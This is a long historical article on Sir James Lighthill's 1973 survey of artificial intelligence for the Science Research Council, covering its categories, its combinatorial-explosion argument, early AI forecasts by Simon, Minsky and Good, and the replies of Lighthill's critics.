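# The Lighthill report's 1973 verdict on the early promises of artificial intelligence

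## The report, its verdict and the reason it gave

The Lighthill report is a survey of artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. The British mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote it in 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of university science in Britain. The SRC published it in 1973 as "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey". Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had achieved its promised impact. He was most critical of the work on robots and general problem solving, which many researchers considered central to the field. Later writers have often blamed the report for the lean years that followed in British AI.

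### The commission

Lighthill came to AI from fluid dynamics. Harper and Powell (2009), in *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill FRS*, trace a career that began with wartime research on supersonic flight and took him to a chair of applied mathematics at Manchester at the age of 26. In 1952 he founded aeroacoustics, the study of the sound that moving air generates, which directly helped make jet engines quieter. From 1959 to 1964 he ran the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, which had a staff of 8,000. By 1971 he was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge and had begun studying the mechanics of blood flow and of swimming fish. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, finds one lasting conviction behind this work, that the best research stays tightly coupled to practical problems. That conviction is relevant to how Lighthill sorted AI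 into good and bad.

Brian Flowers, the chairman of the SRC, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971 to ask for "a considered appreciation of the subject of artificial intelligence", including its achievements, practitioners, promise and needs. He wanted it to help form policy. Applications for AI grants were growing, and Edinburgh, one of the two main British centres along with Sussex, wanted an American computer, the DEC10, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online copy of the 1973 volume.

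The SRC said it chose an outsider to get an unbiased view, but Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, says the report's independence is somewhat debated. Agar, who worked through Lighthill's papers, argues that the SRC steered Lighthill beforehand. Donald Michie, the founder of AI research at Edinburgh, also objected to the procedure. In *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Michie (1990) insisted that Flowers commissioned the survey on a personal basis and never referred it to the SRC's governing Council, which had its own committee's review of computing to use.

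In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) set out to describe how the field looked to "a lay person" after two months of reading, conversation and correspondence, and he listed about fifty people whose writings or comments he had used. His expenses, which Agar found in the archive, record thirty-nine whole days of work at £12.60 a day. Lighthill submitted the report in March 1972. The published text is dated July 1972 and omits all his specific comments on British research.

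The report appeared in April 1973 as the first part of *Artificial intelligence* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, a volume that the SRC called a paper symposium. Four scientists commented on the report in the same volume. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, and Michie defended the work Lighthill had condemned. Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind at Edinburgh, also basically agreed, with one main reservation.

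### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill divided AI research by its long-term motive. Category A, advanced automation, covers attempts to replace human beings with machines for a definite industrial, military, mathematical or scientific purpose, such as reading typewritten characters. Category C covers computer models of the nervous system and of psychology, such as a simulated network of nerve cells used to test a hypothesis about how the cerebellar cortex works. Lighthill found the aims of both perfectly clear. He also thought that A had more in common with control engineering and general computer science, and C with neurobiology and psychology, than the two had with each other.

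The remaining category, B, stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". A robot in Lighthill's sense mimics some human functions without doing a useful job, so an industrial assembly machine would fall under A. His examples of B included programs that move coloured blocks around a table top and programs that play chess.

If A and C belonged with other subjects, the case for AI as a single field depended entirely on B, and Lighthill saw B's main justification as what it could contribute to A and C. Sutherland kept the label B but used it to mean basic research with its own scientific aims.

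### The verdict

The report has four sections, and the verdict is in the opening paragraph of the third, "Past disappointments". Lighthill reported that most workers in AI and related fields confessed to disappointment with the previous twenty-five years, which he counted from a 1947 article by Alan Turing. They had entered the field around 1950, or even around 1960, with high hopes. "In no part of the field", he wrote, had the discoveries so far produced "the major impact that was then promised". "Then" refers to the years when they entered the field, but Lighthill cited no particular promise from that time and named nobody who had made one. He distinguished the hopes of ordinary researchers from certain publicised predictions, which had gone further and whose failure had added to the researchers' embarrassment.

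So the verdict concerns impact measured against promise. It leaves room for real achievements, and in categories A and C Lighthill found some.

He judged category A against what conventional engineers had achieved in the same period. Smith's Aviation, a British firm, had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system that outperformed human pilots. Before certifying it, the Air Registration Board had required convincing evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million times. AI had achieved little by comparison. Printed characters had turned out to be surprisingly hard to recognise, handwriting looked out of reach, and the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". For machine translation, which he called the most notorious disappointment, he relied on a critical 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences. He did credit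 AI with several programming languages that had proved useful well beyond the field, and with a program called Heuristic Dendral. Given a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the masses of the fragments into which its molecules break), Dendral lists the chemical structures that could have produced it, the most plausible first.

In category C, psychologists benefited most, because trying to turn a theory into a working program exposed theories that could never work. Some of the best models came from experimenters who already knew the data well. But neurobiologists had made some of their most remarkable discoveries about the visual cortex without computer modelling. Lighthill thought the balance of disappointment and solid achievement in A and C was perhaps typical of science as a whole, a much milder finding than the verdict sentence suggests on its own.

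He was severe about category B. Robots needed a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of obviously different shapes. Builders had great difficulty matching even the eye-limb coordination that an octopus can learn. After twenty-five years of effort, the best chess programs played like an English county club player, and masters beat them easily. A general-purpose problem solver, which he took to be the field's long-term goal, seemed "as remote as ever".

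Lighthill hesitated over a program by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which accepted commands and answered questions in English about an imaginary table top with blocks on it. Some researchers told him that it had revived their faith in a unified field, and he admired it enough to add a postscript. But he thought its main contribution was to the study of human language, which belongs to category C, and he observed that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks. He still concluded that category B was failing to connect A and C, and he expected those two to split apart over the next twenty-five years and join their neighbouring fields.

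### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill gave many specific reasons for these failures but, "as a mathematician", singled out one general cause, which was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He meant that the number of ways of grouping the items in a store of knowledge grows explosively as the store gets bigger, so a method that works with a small store fails with a large one. Sutherland restated the problem for a program that searches for a path to a goal. With *n* alternatives at each of *r* steps, there are *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible paths.

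In a board game where each player always has 30 legal moves, looking one turn ahead (one move by one player) means considering 30 lines of play. Looking two turns ahead means considering 30 × 30, or 900. Four turns give 30<sup>4</sup>, or 810,000, and eight turns give 30<sup>8</sup>, or about 656 billion. A computer that checks 1,000 lines a second would finish the four-turn search in thirteen and a half minutes, but the eight-turn search would take almost 21 years.

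A computer 1,000 times faster would use nearly all of its extra speed going from four turns to six, because two extra turns multiply the work by 900. The eight-turn search would still take more than a week. Finishing it in the original thirteen and a half minutes would require a machine 810,000 times as fast as the first.

In the 1950s and early 1960s, many researchers were optimistic about programs that would prove mathematical theorems by the general procedures of logic. Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion had ended those hopes by "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He also used it to explain why machines that learned to recognise spoken words seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and why Winograd's methods would not extend to a much wider range of topics.

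Neither Sutherland nor the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy disputed the arithmetic of the combinatorial explosion, but both objected to the idea that anyone had overlooked it. Sutherland answered that AI workers had realised this for years, and that the subject would be dull if a computer could become intelligent by crunching through huge searches at random. McCarthy wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic", one of the most common words in their literature, usually meant a device for reducing it. He did allow that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

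A heuristic is a guess about where to look that nobody can prove correct but that usually leads somewhere sensible. Needham gave everyday examples, such as looking for a letter from the SRC in the file marked "SRC", or travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh via London.

In the board game, a cleverer search can save a lot of work. In his own comment, Michie listed alpha-beta pruning among the field's methods for cutting down search trees. Suppose a program has found that one move leaves it at least level. If it then finds that one of the opponent's replies to a second move wins a piece, it can drop that move without examining the other 29 replies, because the move is already worse than the first. Pruning of this kind gives the same answer as a full search.

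The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. It is greatest when the program always tries the strongest move first, because it then has to prove only two things. The first is that the player to move can secure a certain result whatever the opponent does. This requires checking one move at each of the player's four turns and all 30 at each of the opponent's four, which makes 30<sup>4</sup> lines. The second is that the opponent can prevent anything better, which takes another 30<sup>4</sup> lines with the roles reversed. The two sets have one line in common, so the total is 810,000 + 810,000 − 1 = 1,619,999. This cuts the search from 656 billion lines to about 1.6 million, and the time it takes on the slow computer from almost 21 years to 27 minutes.

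This is a strong answer to the charge of ignorance but only a partial answer to the explosion itself. At its best, the pruning roughly doubles the number of turns a program can look ahead before the growth resumes, and looking sixteen turns ahead would still take about 1.3 trillion lines. If the program tries moves in a bad order, the pruning can save nothing. To try strong moves first, a program needs some way of telling which moves are likely to be strong, and in 1972 that came from people who knew the game.

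Lighthill's second argument, which the replies did not refute, was that programs in both A and B succeeded only when their programmers had built in a large amount of detailed human knowledge about one problem domain. Dendral worked because of extremely careful study of how chemical structures relate to mass spectra. Chess programs depended on an evaluation function, a formula for scoring positions that people had devised from their own skill at the game, while the computer contributed speed and reliability. Lighthill defined "heuristic" as the use of such stored human experience, a usage that McCarthy called non-standard. McCarthy also pointed out that, in chess experiments, the choice of which lines to examine had mattered even more than the scoring of final positions, but this moves the human contribution to another part of the program without removing it.

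Sutherland thought it did not matter who had supplied the heuristics. He argued that category B was meant to investigate exactly this question of how to express knowledge so that a machine can use it, and that the methods for combining heuristics were general even where the heuristics were not. This is a persuasive defence of the research, but he conceded that "no solution is in sight" to the problem of making a program create its own heuristics. McCarthy reported that most AI researchers wanted more progress on representing knowledge before they expected much from programs that acquired it themselves.

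Although Needham sided with Lighthill, he offered one counterexample to the suspicion that heuristics obey no general principles. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had proved that a search guided by estimates of the remaining distance will find a shortest route if the estimates are never too high. The theorem applies to any problem that one can draw as a finite network of states with a step-by-step route to the goal. It does not provide the estimates, which came from a person in the programs Lighthill described.

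## What had been promised, and by whom

Lighthill's verdict depends on the word "promised", but he did not say who had made the promises, and he may not have meant pledges. Elsewhere in the report, in Chilton Computing's copy, he found "definite (though not overwhelming) promise" in categories A and C, where the word means good prospects. If "promised" has the same sense, the verdict compares the field's results with what it had seemed likely to produce when people entered it around 1950 or 1960.

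Lighthill gave no dates for the publicised predictions that had gone further, and did not say whether they came from scientists or from the press. The press did take an interest. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, published in the business magazine *Fortune*, described the fear that computers would become intelligent enough to relegate people to an inferior role.

The only predictions Lighthill reported were new ones. "Able and respected scientists", whom he did not name, had written to him in 1972 that AI was another step in evolution. They also raised the possibility of "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base" in the 1980s, and of machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by 2000. None of these predictions could have failed by 1972, but Lighthill used them to justify comparing robot research with its early hopes. He admitted that it might seem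 fairer to judge the research by its achievements, but he thought the comparison reasonable while people were still making wild predictions. He also said that most students of general problem-solving programs had come to accept an opposite forecast, that a highly general system able to learn from a large store of knowledge was unrealistic in the twentieth century.

Checking the verdict against particular promises therefore requires sources outside the report. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of the early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-making organisation. The vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable. Muehlhauser thought sceptical researchers might have had less reason than optimists to write about the subject, in which case the surviving forecasts make the field look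 more hopeful than it was.

### Machine translation

Machine translation is the clearest case of someone publicly promising a result by a certain date and missing it. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program in New York that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its builders had chosen the sentences beforehand. In IBM's press release, Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown team, forecast that computers might well be translating between several languages in important subject areas within five years, perhaps three, which meant by 1959 or perhaps 1957.

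In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed what government funding for machine translation had produced. It found that computers could not yet translate ordinary scientific writing and were unlikely to manage it soon, in the account that Muehlhauser quotes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. According to the textbook, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Lighthill relied on this review and thought that nothing since 1966 had undermined it.

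Some researchers had been more careful than Dostert. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that computers could translate, but rather poorly, perhaps well enough to give a reader the general idea. He thought first-rate translation would require a program with some primitive notion of what the text meant, and he warned that this step might take some time.

Needham thought the translation research had been intellectually worthwhile, but even he called it a technological failure. He also counted it among the activities that had not been called AI. The Georgetown demonstration took place before the field had that name. Lighthill put translation in category A, so its failure counts against AI as he defined it, but AI researchers could fairly reply that they had not made this promise.

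### Theorems, speech and print

The scientists who named the field set themselves a much shorter deadline. McCarthy, Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester organised a research project at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Their proposal, quoted in Dr. Dobb's, predicted "a significant advance" on one or more problems, such as making machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, if a carefully selected group worked together for a summer. The prediction is too vague to judge, but McCarthy said fifty years later that the workshop had not met his expectations, mainly because AI was harder than the organisers had thought.

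The hopes for theorem proving had a mathematical basis. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", the completeness theorem guarantees that every statement which follows from a set of axioms has a proof of finite length. A program that works through all possible proofs, shortest first, will therefore find one eventually. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and if the statement does not follow from the axioms, the program may run for ever. The early optimism drew on this guarantee of eventual success. It ended because of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible proofs grows so quickly with their length that a program cannot search them in a practical amount of time.

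Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that used heuristics to look for proofs. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a standard work on logic by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, and its proof of one of them was more elegant than theirs. This was a real success, but logicians already knew the theorems. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he submitted in October 1960, Marvin Minsky described the theorems that programs were then proving as "of rather undistinguished character".

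Lighthill mentioned great economic incentives for speech recognition but no forecast, so there is no predicted date to check. Even a wildly enthusiastic 1970 article about AI in *Life* magazine said that machines had trouble telling words from noise.

Minsky came closer to a forecast at a panel discussion in 1961, when he bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. He also bet that it could eventually read handwriting faster. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories asked how long they would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. By 1972 Lighthill could report good progress with print but not with handwriting, though Minsky had not lost either bet because he had set no date.

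### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Simon and Newell did set a date for their predictions. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a banquet address that the two had prepared together, at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. It was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind, according to extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020). One designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several handled "the rudiments of chess". Based on these programs and the speed of research, he made four predictions for the ten years to November 1967.

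He first predicted that a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". This failed by a wide margin. Lighthill found that the best programs played at county club level in 1972. According to Creative Computing (1984), the strongest programs in 1974 had ratings just above 1600 on the American scale. Masters start at 2200 on that scale, and Bobby Fischer, who became world champion in 1972, had reached 2780. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated *d* points lower than an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>) points a game. The gap of 1,180 points between the programs and Fischer gives the programs about one point in 900 games.

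The optimism continued after the deadline was missed. In August 1968 McCarthy told David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy bet that none would win a match against him in that time, and the bet still had six years to run when Lighthill wrote.

The second prediction, that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", had also failed. Lighthill described mathematicians who themselves decided what to look for and used computers to generate examples and counter-examples, or to check the last few cases that a proof had left open.

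The prediction that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" is harder to grade. Simon did not say which critics would decide, and neither Lighthill nor his four commentators discussed music. Simon had heard from someone he called a competent judge that music by the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was "aesthetically interesting", but one favourable opinion from 1957 is not enough to count the prediction as met.

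The prediction about psychology was the most successful. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, gives the full wording, which said that most theories in psychology would become either programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The second condition is easy to meet, since a theory in ordinary prose could qualify if it described the mind in terms of how a program works.

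By 1972 computers had changed psychology. Lighthill credited them with "a new range of attitudes to psychological problems", and Longuet-Higgins thought programs were the only medium yet available for formulating an adequate theory of cognition. But Sutherland complained that people trained in conventional mathematics had done much of the modelling in experimental psychology over the past twenty years, mostly with useless results. His account is hard to reconcile with the word "most" in the prediction.

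In an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in an equivalent position.

### Forecasts of general intelligence

The Pittsburgh address also made a far larger claim, that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon gave no year for this, but in 1960 he wrote that machines would be technologically capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, or by 1980. American Heritage (2001) gives the date as 1985, probably because Simon reprinted the passage in a 1965 book.

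Muehlhauser argues that the context makes it less clear that Simon meant machines with general human-level intelligence. Simon was discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. If a machine does accounts ten times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast, more gets done when the machine does the accounts and the person digs the ditches, even though the machine is better at both. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough and changeable surroundings, face-to-face service or certain kinds of problem solving, so he clearly did not expect machines to take over all work by 1980. But comparative advantage allows for machines that are better at everything, so the context softens his technical claim less than Muehlhauser suggests.

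Minsky was cautious at first. In his 1960 survey he thought that intelligent machines would strongly influence the coming era and quite possibly dominate it, but he said he did not mean to guess about the future. In 1961, when he was 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. In *Computation*, Minsky (1967) dropped the "may" and was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means by 1992 to 1997.

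I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave more precise dates and revised them several times. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that "a really useful artificial brain" would come within a century. If it did, he guessed it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. Good expected people to use such a machine to design a better one, at which point progress in science and technology would explode.

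In 1962 Good predicted that this explosion would happen in 1978, at a cost of 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or about $500 million give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, meaning one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By 1970 he estimated that this machine would arrive in 1994, plus or minus ten years. Although the forecasts do not all describe exactly the same event, the wait Good predicted grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970.

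In a second-hand account from 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

Other scientists expected much less. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work in partnership until then, but said this period might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years. In 1963 Shannon thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

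### The *Life* quotation

One of the most quoted and least reliable forecasts of the period appeared in the *Life* article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), which quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level. Darrach wrote that many other researchers thought this timetable wishful and asked for 15 years. He also predicted that a chess program would probably beat the masters in four or five years.

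Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, according to the histories Muehlhauser consulted. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot Darrach wrote about, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described hurrying down a corridor after the robot while it inspected one room after another, but Raphael said that his team had been changing computers throughout the visit and had never demonstrated anything. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

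In a 1997 book, Minsky said that he had shared McCarthy's view at the time, which was that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, so what Minsky expected in 1970 remains uncertain. Even if the quotation were accurate, it would not help explain the verdict, because the earliest date in it is 1973.

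### The 1972 survey

A survey from 1972 is better evidence of what the field as a whole expected. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence, and Michie published the results in 1973. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer (percentages are rounded). The median answer therefore falls between 1992 and 2022.

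The respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were, and their answers cannot show what they had expected in 1960, before the disappointments. But the survey supports Lighthill's claim that the boldest predictions went well beyond the majority view. His correspondents thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, while nearly three quarters of the survey's respondents did not expect human-level machines until after 1992.

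### Which forecasts had failed

The table sorts the main dated forecasts by their state when Lighthill wrote.

| Forecast | Due date | State in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: machine translation in important subject areas | 1957–59 | Failed |
| Simon and Newell: world chess champion | 1967 | Failed |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1967 | Failed |
| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1967 | No clear evidence that it was met |
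| Simon and Newell: psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Partly met |
| Good, 1959: useful artificial brain | 1972–89 | Range just beginning |
| McCarthy, 1963, according to Moravec: fully intelligent machine | 1973 | Not yet due |
| Good, 1962: explosion in science | 1978 | Not yet due |
| McCarthy, 1968: program able to beat Levy at chess | 1978 | Not yet due |
| Simon, 1960: machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Not yet due |
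| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Not yet due |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | about 1992–97 | Not yet due |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Not yet due |

The forecasts that had clearly failed were all about particular tasks. Those about general intelligence, which later writers quote most often, may have looked unlikely in 1972, but their deadlines had not yet passed. The forecasts of 1967 and 1970 also came too late to have raised the hopes of people who entered the field around 1950 or 1960.

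Lighthill documented his disappointment most fully for translation, in his category A, and chess, in his category B. In each case a dated public forecast had failed, although he mentioned neither forecast. The only dated forecast on record for category C, the prediction about psychology, had partly come true. The record of forecasts therefore gives less support to his claim that the promised impact had come "in no part of the field".

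## Whether the verdict was fair

Lighthill's verdict rests on four premises, and his critics objected to all of them. He assumed that the hopes people had when they entered AI were a fair standard for judging the field, and that a "major impact" meant either beating conventional engineering or contributing to the study of the brain and mind. He also had to show that no part of the field had met this standard by 1972, and that two months of reading and correspondence were enough to find out.

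### Early hopes as a yardstick

In Chilton Computing's copy of the paper symposium, Sutherland said the failure of the wilder forecasts was irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. He thought it would have been remarkable if a handful of scientists had taken 25 years to match an intelligence that took a million years to evolve. Researchers had learned that intelligence was more complicated than many people had supposed, which he thought made the subject more interesting.

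Lighthill had anticipated this objection by pointing to the wild predictions that scientists were still making in 1972. People other than his correspondents also considered dramatic possibilities. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the computer scientists surveyed that year were roughly divided between those who saw a negligible risk of an AI takeover and those who saw a substantial one.

Failed forecasts are mainly a reason to distrust the next forecast. They are much weaker evidence about the research itself, since a program can teach people something useful even if it does less than its author expected. The Science Research Council had some reason to care about both the forecasts and the research, because grant applicants usually argue from what they expect to achieve.

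The argument about predictions reached television in June 1973, when Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the neuropsychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The University of Edinburgh's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* includes the BBC recording. According to the programme's unsigned description, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, some people had predicted about 20 years earlier that robots would rival or outstrip human beings in a wide range of activities by 2000, which was still 27 years away when the debate took place.

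In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy wrote that making machines as intelligent as humans might take a long time, and asked why anyone should say that the field had failed after 25 years. This is a good defence of researchers who had set no date, but it does not help Simon and Newell, who had predicted a computer chess champion by 1967.

In a letter to the BBC producer, McCarthy (1974) called the edited broadcast fair but regretted one cut. Lighthill had said in the debate that hydrodynamics, his own field, was also to some extent played out. The programme cut this remark but kept McCarthy's dig at it. McCarthy thought viewers who knew more about physics than about AI could have used the remark to judge how pessimistic Lighthill was in general.

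### What counts as a major impact

In category A, Lighthill wanted AI to do better than ordinary engineers had done over the same period. Besides the automatic landing system, he cited a British firm, Image Analysing Computers, which used conventional programming to measure metal grains and blood cells in microscope images.

McCarthy replied that nobody would use AI to land an aircraft at a normal airport, where radio signals give the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight runway and the airport guarantees that nothing is in the way. AI would matter on a dirt strip without radio aids, where the system would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from roads and watch out for cows and potholes. Driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still.

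Lighthill had picked a problem that suited conventional methods, but McCarthy admitted that AI was not nearly ready to solve the harder ones. Waymo, for example, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, until 2020.

The critics' more basic objection was that AI had scientific aims of its own. McCarthy thought its main activity was, or should be, studying the structure of information and problem solving, independently of applications and of how brains work. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player has neurons or transistors. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) gave the goal as "a systematic theory of intelligent processes, wherever they may be found".

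At the symposium, Michie made the point with an example from Lighthill's own subject. Engineers build wind tunnels to test ideas about airflow, but the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. Michie regarded robots as similar test equipment, and thought a theory of intelligence would be the real link between categories A and C.

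Sutherland gave an example of what category B had discovered. A program that interprets pictures of solid blocks in fixed steps, finding the lines, then the regions they enclose and then the objects, fails on images of real scenes because it misses some edges and finds lines where there are none. It has to go back and look for missing edges, using information about which solid shapes are plausible. Researchers had not appreciated how messy real images were until they gave them to machines, and for Sutherland this was the scientific case for building robots.

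Needham was unimpressed by Sutherland's argument. Sutherland had presented the failure of fixed steps as a recent insight that also applied to language, but Needham had encountered the idea in computational linguistics sixteen years earlier, and it was not new then. He also did not believe that category B could be justified by its side effects. Of its main aim, he joked that between studying people and building useful machines there was room for making machines "do complicated and useless things".

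Longuet-Higgins agreed with Lighthill that AI's main scientific value was what it could reveal about human thought, but he felt Lighthill attached more importance to the brain's hardware than to its software. He wanted programs that expressed abstract theories of abilities such as language and vision, and he suggested "cognitive science" as a name for the group of subjects that would benefit. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's kind of basic research. Abilities as different as discovering a theorem and reading an aunt's handwriting seemed to him to involve the same skill of instantly bringing together a wide range of knowledge.

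Lighthill never explained why a general theory of intelligence would not be worth having, so his standard left out something important. But AI would not have rated highly by his critics' standard either. Michie, one of those critics, wrote that the AI equivalent of aerodynamics was still "at a primitive stage".

### The work that Lighthill praised

Lighthill's claim covered every part of the field, so a single clear success would refute it. The best candidates are Dendral, the list-processing languages and Winograd's program, all of which he praised.

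Dendral worked, and McCarthy considered it a practical application with a specifically AI character. But it dealt with one specialised problem in chemistry, and Lighthill called its success only "relatively good". In *Lighthill 17 years on*, the former civil servant Lam (1990) called Dendral a jewel in AI's crown. He was surprised that there had not been more programs like it, and was unsure how much anyone was seriously using it.

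The list-processing languages had a much wider effect. A conventional program had to reserve memory for its data in advance. In a list-processing language, each item is stored with the address of the next, so a list can grow or shrink while the program runs. Newell, Shaw and Simon devised the technique for AI, and Lighthill found the resulting languages "invaluable in a wide range of programming activity". McCarthy's work on one of them, LISP, led him to propose the conditional expression ("if this, then that, otherwise the other") for ALGOL 60, a general-purpose language. McCarthy added that the first proposals for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, were motivated by AI.

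This came closest to a major impact, but it was a by-product of the field, not what people had hoped for when they entered it. McCarthy conceded that most of AI's practical contributions were peripheral to its central ideas and might have been developed without AI in mind. The verdict is therefore fair as Lighthill worded it, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that AI had produced nothing widely useful.

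Winograd's program is a harder case because Lighthill credited it mainly to category C. Sutherland objected that Winograd had relied on ten years of work in category B, including LISP and PLANNER, a problem-solving language developed mostly by Carl Hewitt. Lighthill had already defined robots so that any useful one belonged to category A. If he could also move a successful program to category C because it helped explain human language, almost nothing could count as a success for category B.

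The boundaries between the categories were also unclear. Sutherland could not tell who was supposed to be working in B, and even McCarthy wrote that Lighthill had put computer chess in A, when it was in B. These problems seriously weaken Lighthill's contrast between B and the other categories. They weaken the verdict less, because a program that could discuss only blocks on a table had not yet had a major impact outside research, whichever category it belonged to.

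### The two-month survey

Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. Lighthill listed McCarthy, Minsky, Nilsson, Raphael and the logician J. A. Robinson among about fifty people, but Michie said Lighthill had only read their work. The people Agar names from Lighthill's list of outsiders to contact were all at British institutions.

Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one, so a survey of British opinion would cover less than 5% of the work in the two countries. This matters because Lighthill began his case by saying that "most workers" confessed to disappointment. Sutherland said that a visit to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he considered the most important AI laboratory, would soon dispel the impression that most workers were disappointed.

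McCarthy complained that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers. The complaint is slightly unfair, since Lighthill did name Winograd's thesis and Turing's 1947 article, but readers had no way to check most of his judgements. The SRC had also given him what Bushell calls "quite a strong steer", which casts doubt on his independence.

Michie's objection to the three categories is less convincing. Agar found that Michie had drawn a very similar map in a report on British computing research, delivered to the SRC in the mid-1960s. The map showed the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, computer-based brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

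McCarthy also admitted that Lighthill had no good survey to rely on, because nobody had written a comprehensive one. He attributed this partly to confusion in the field about its main approaches and achievements. He thought too many researchers were content to make a computer do something new without explaining how the program worked or what it revealed about intelligence. He also wrote that the inventors of some general problem-solving schemes had published predictions based on mistaken ideas about what those schemes could do, and he wished such people would express their hopes more cautiously.

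McCarthy judged that AI overall had been "only moderately successful", with solid progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences. Lighthill had called the balance of success and disappointment in categories A and C perhaps typical of science. Despite the faults of his survey, this was close to McCarthy's view of the whole field, and the two disagreed mainly about category B.

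### Lighthill's own forecasts

Lighthill ended his report with an outlook for the 25 years to 1997. He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century because he thought that period too uncertain to be worth discussing. According to Agar, the newsletter *Machine Intelligence News* published an interview with him in 1986 titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

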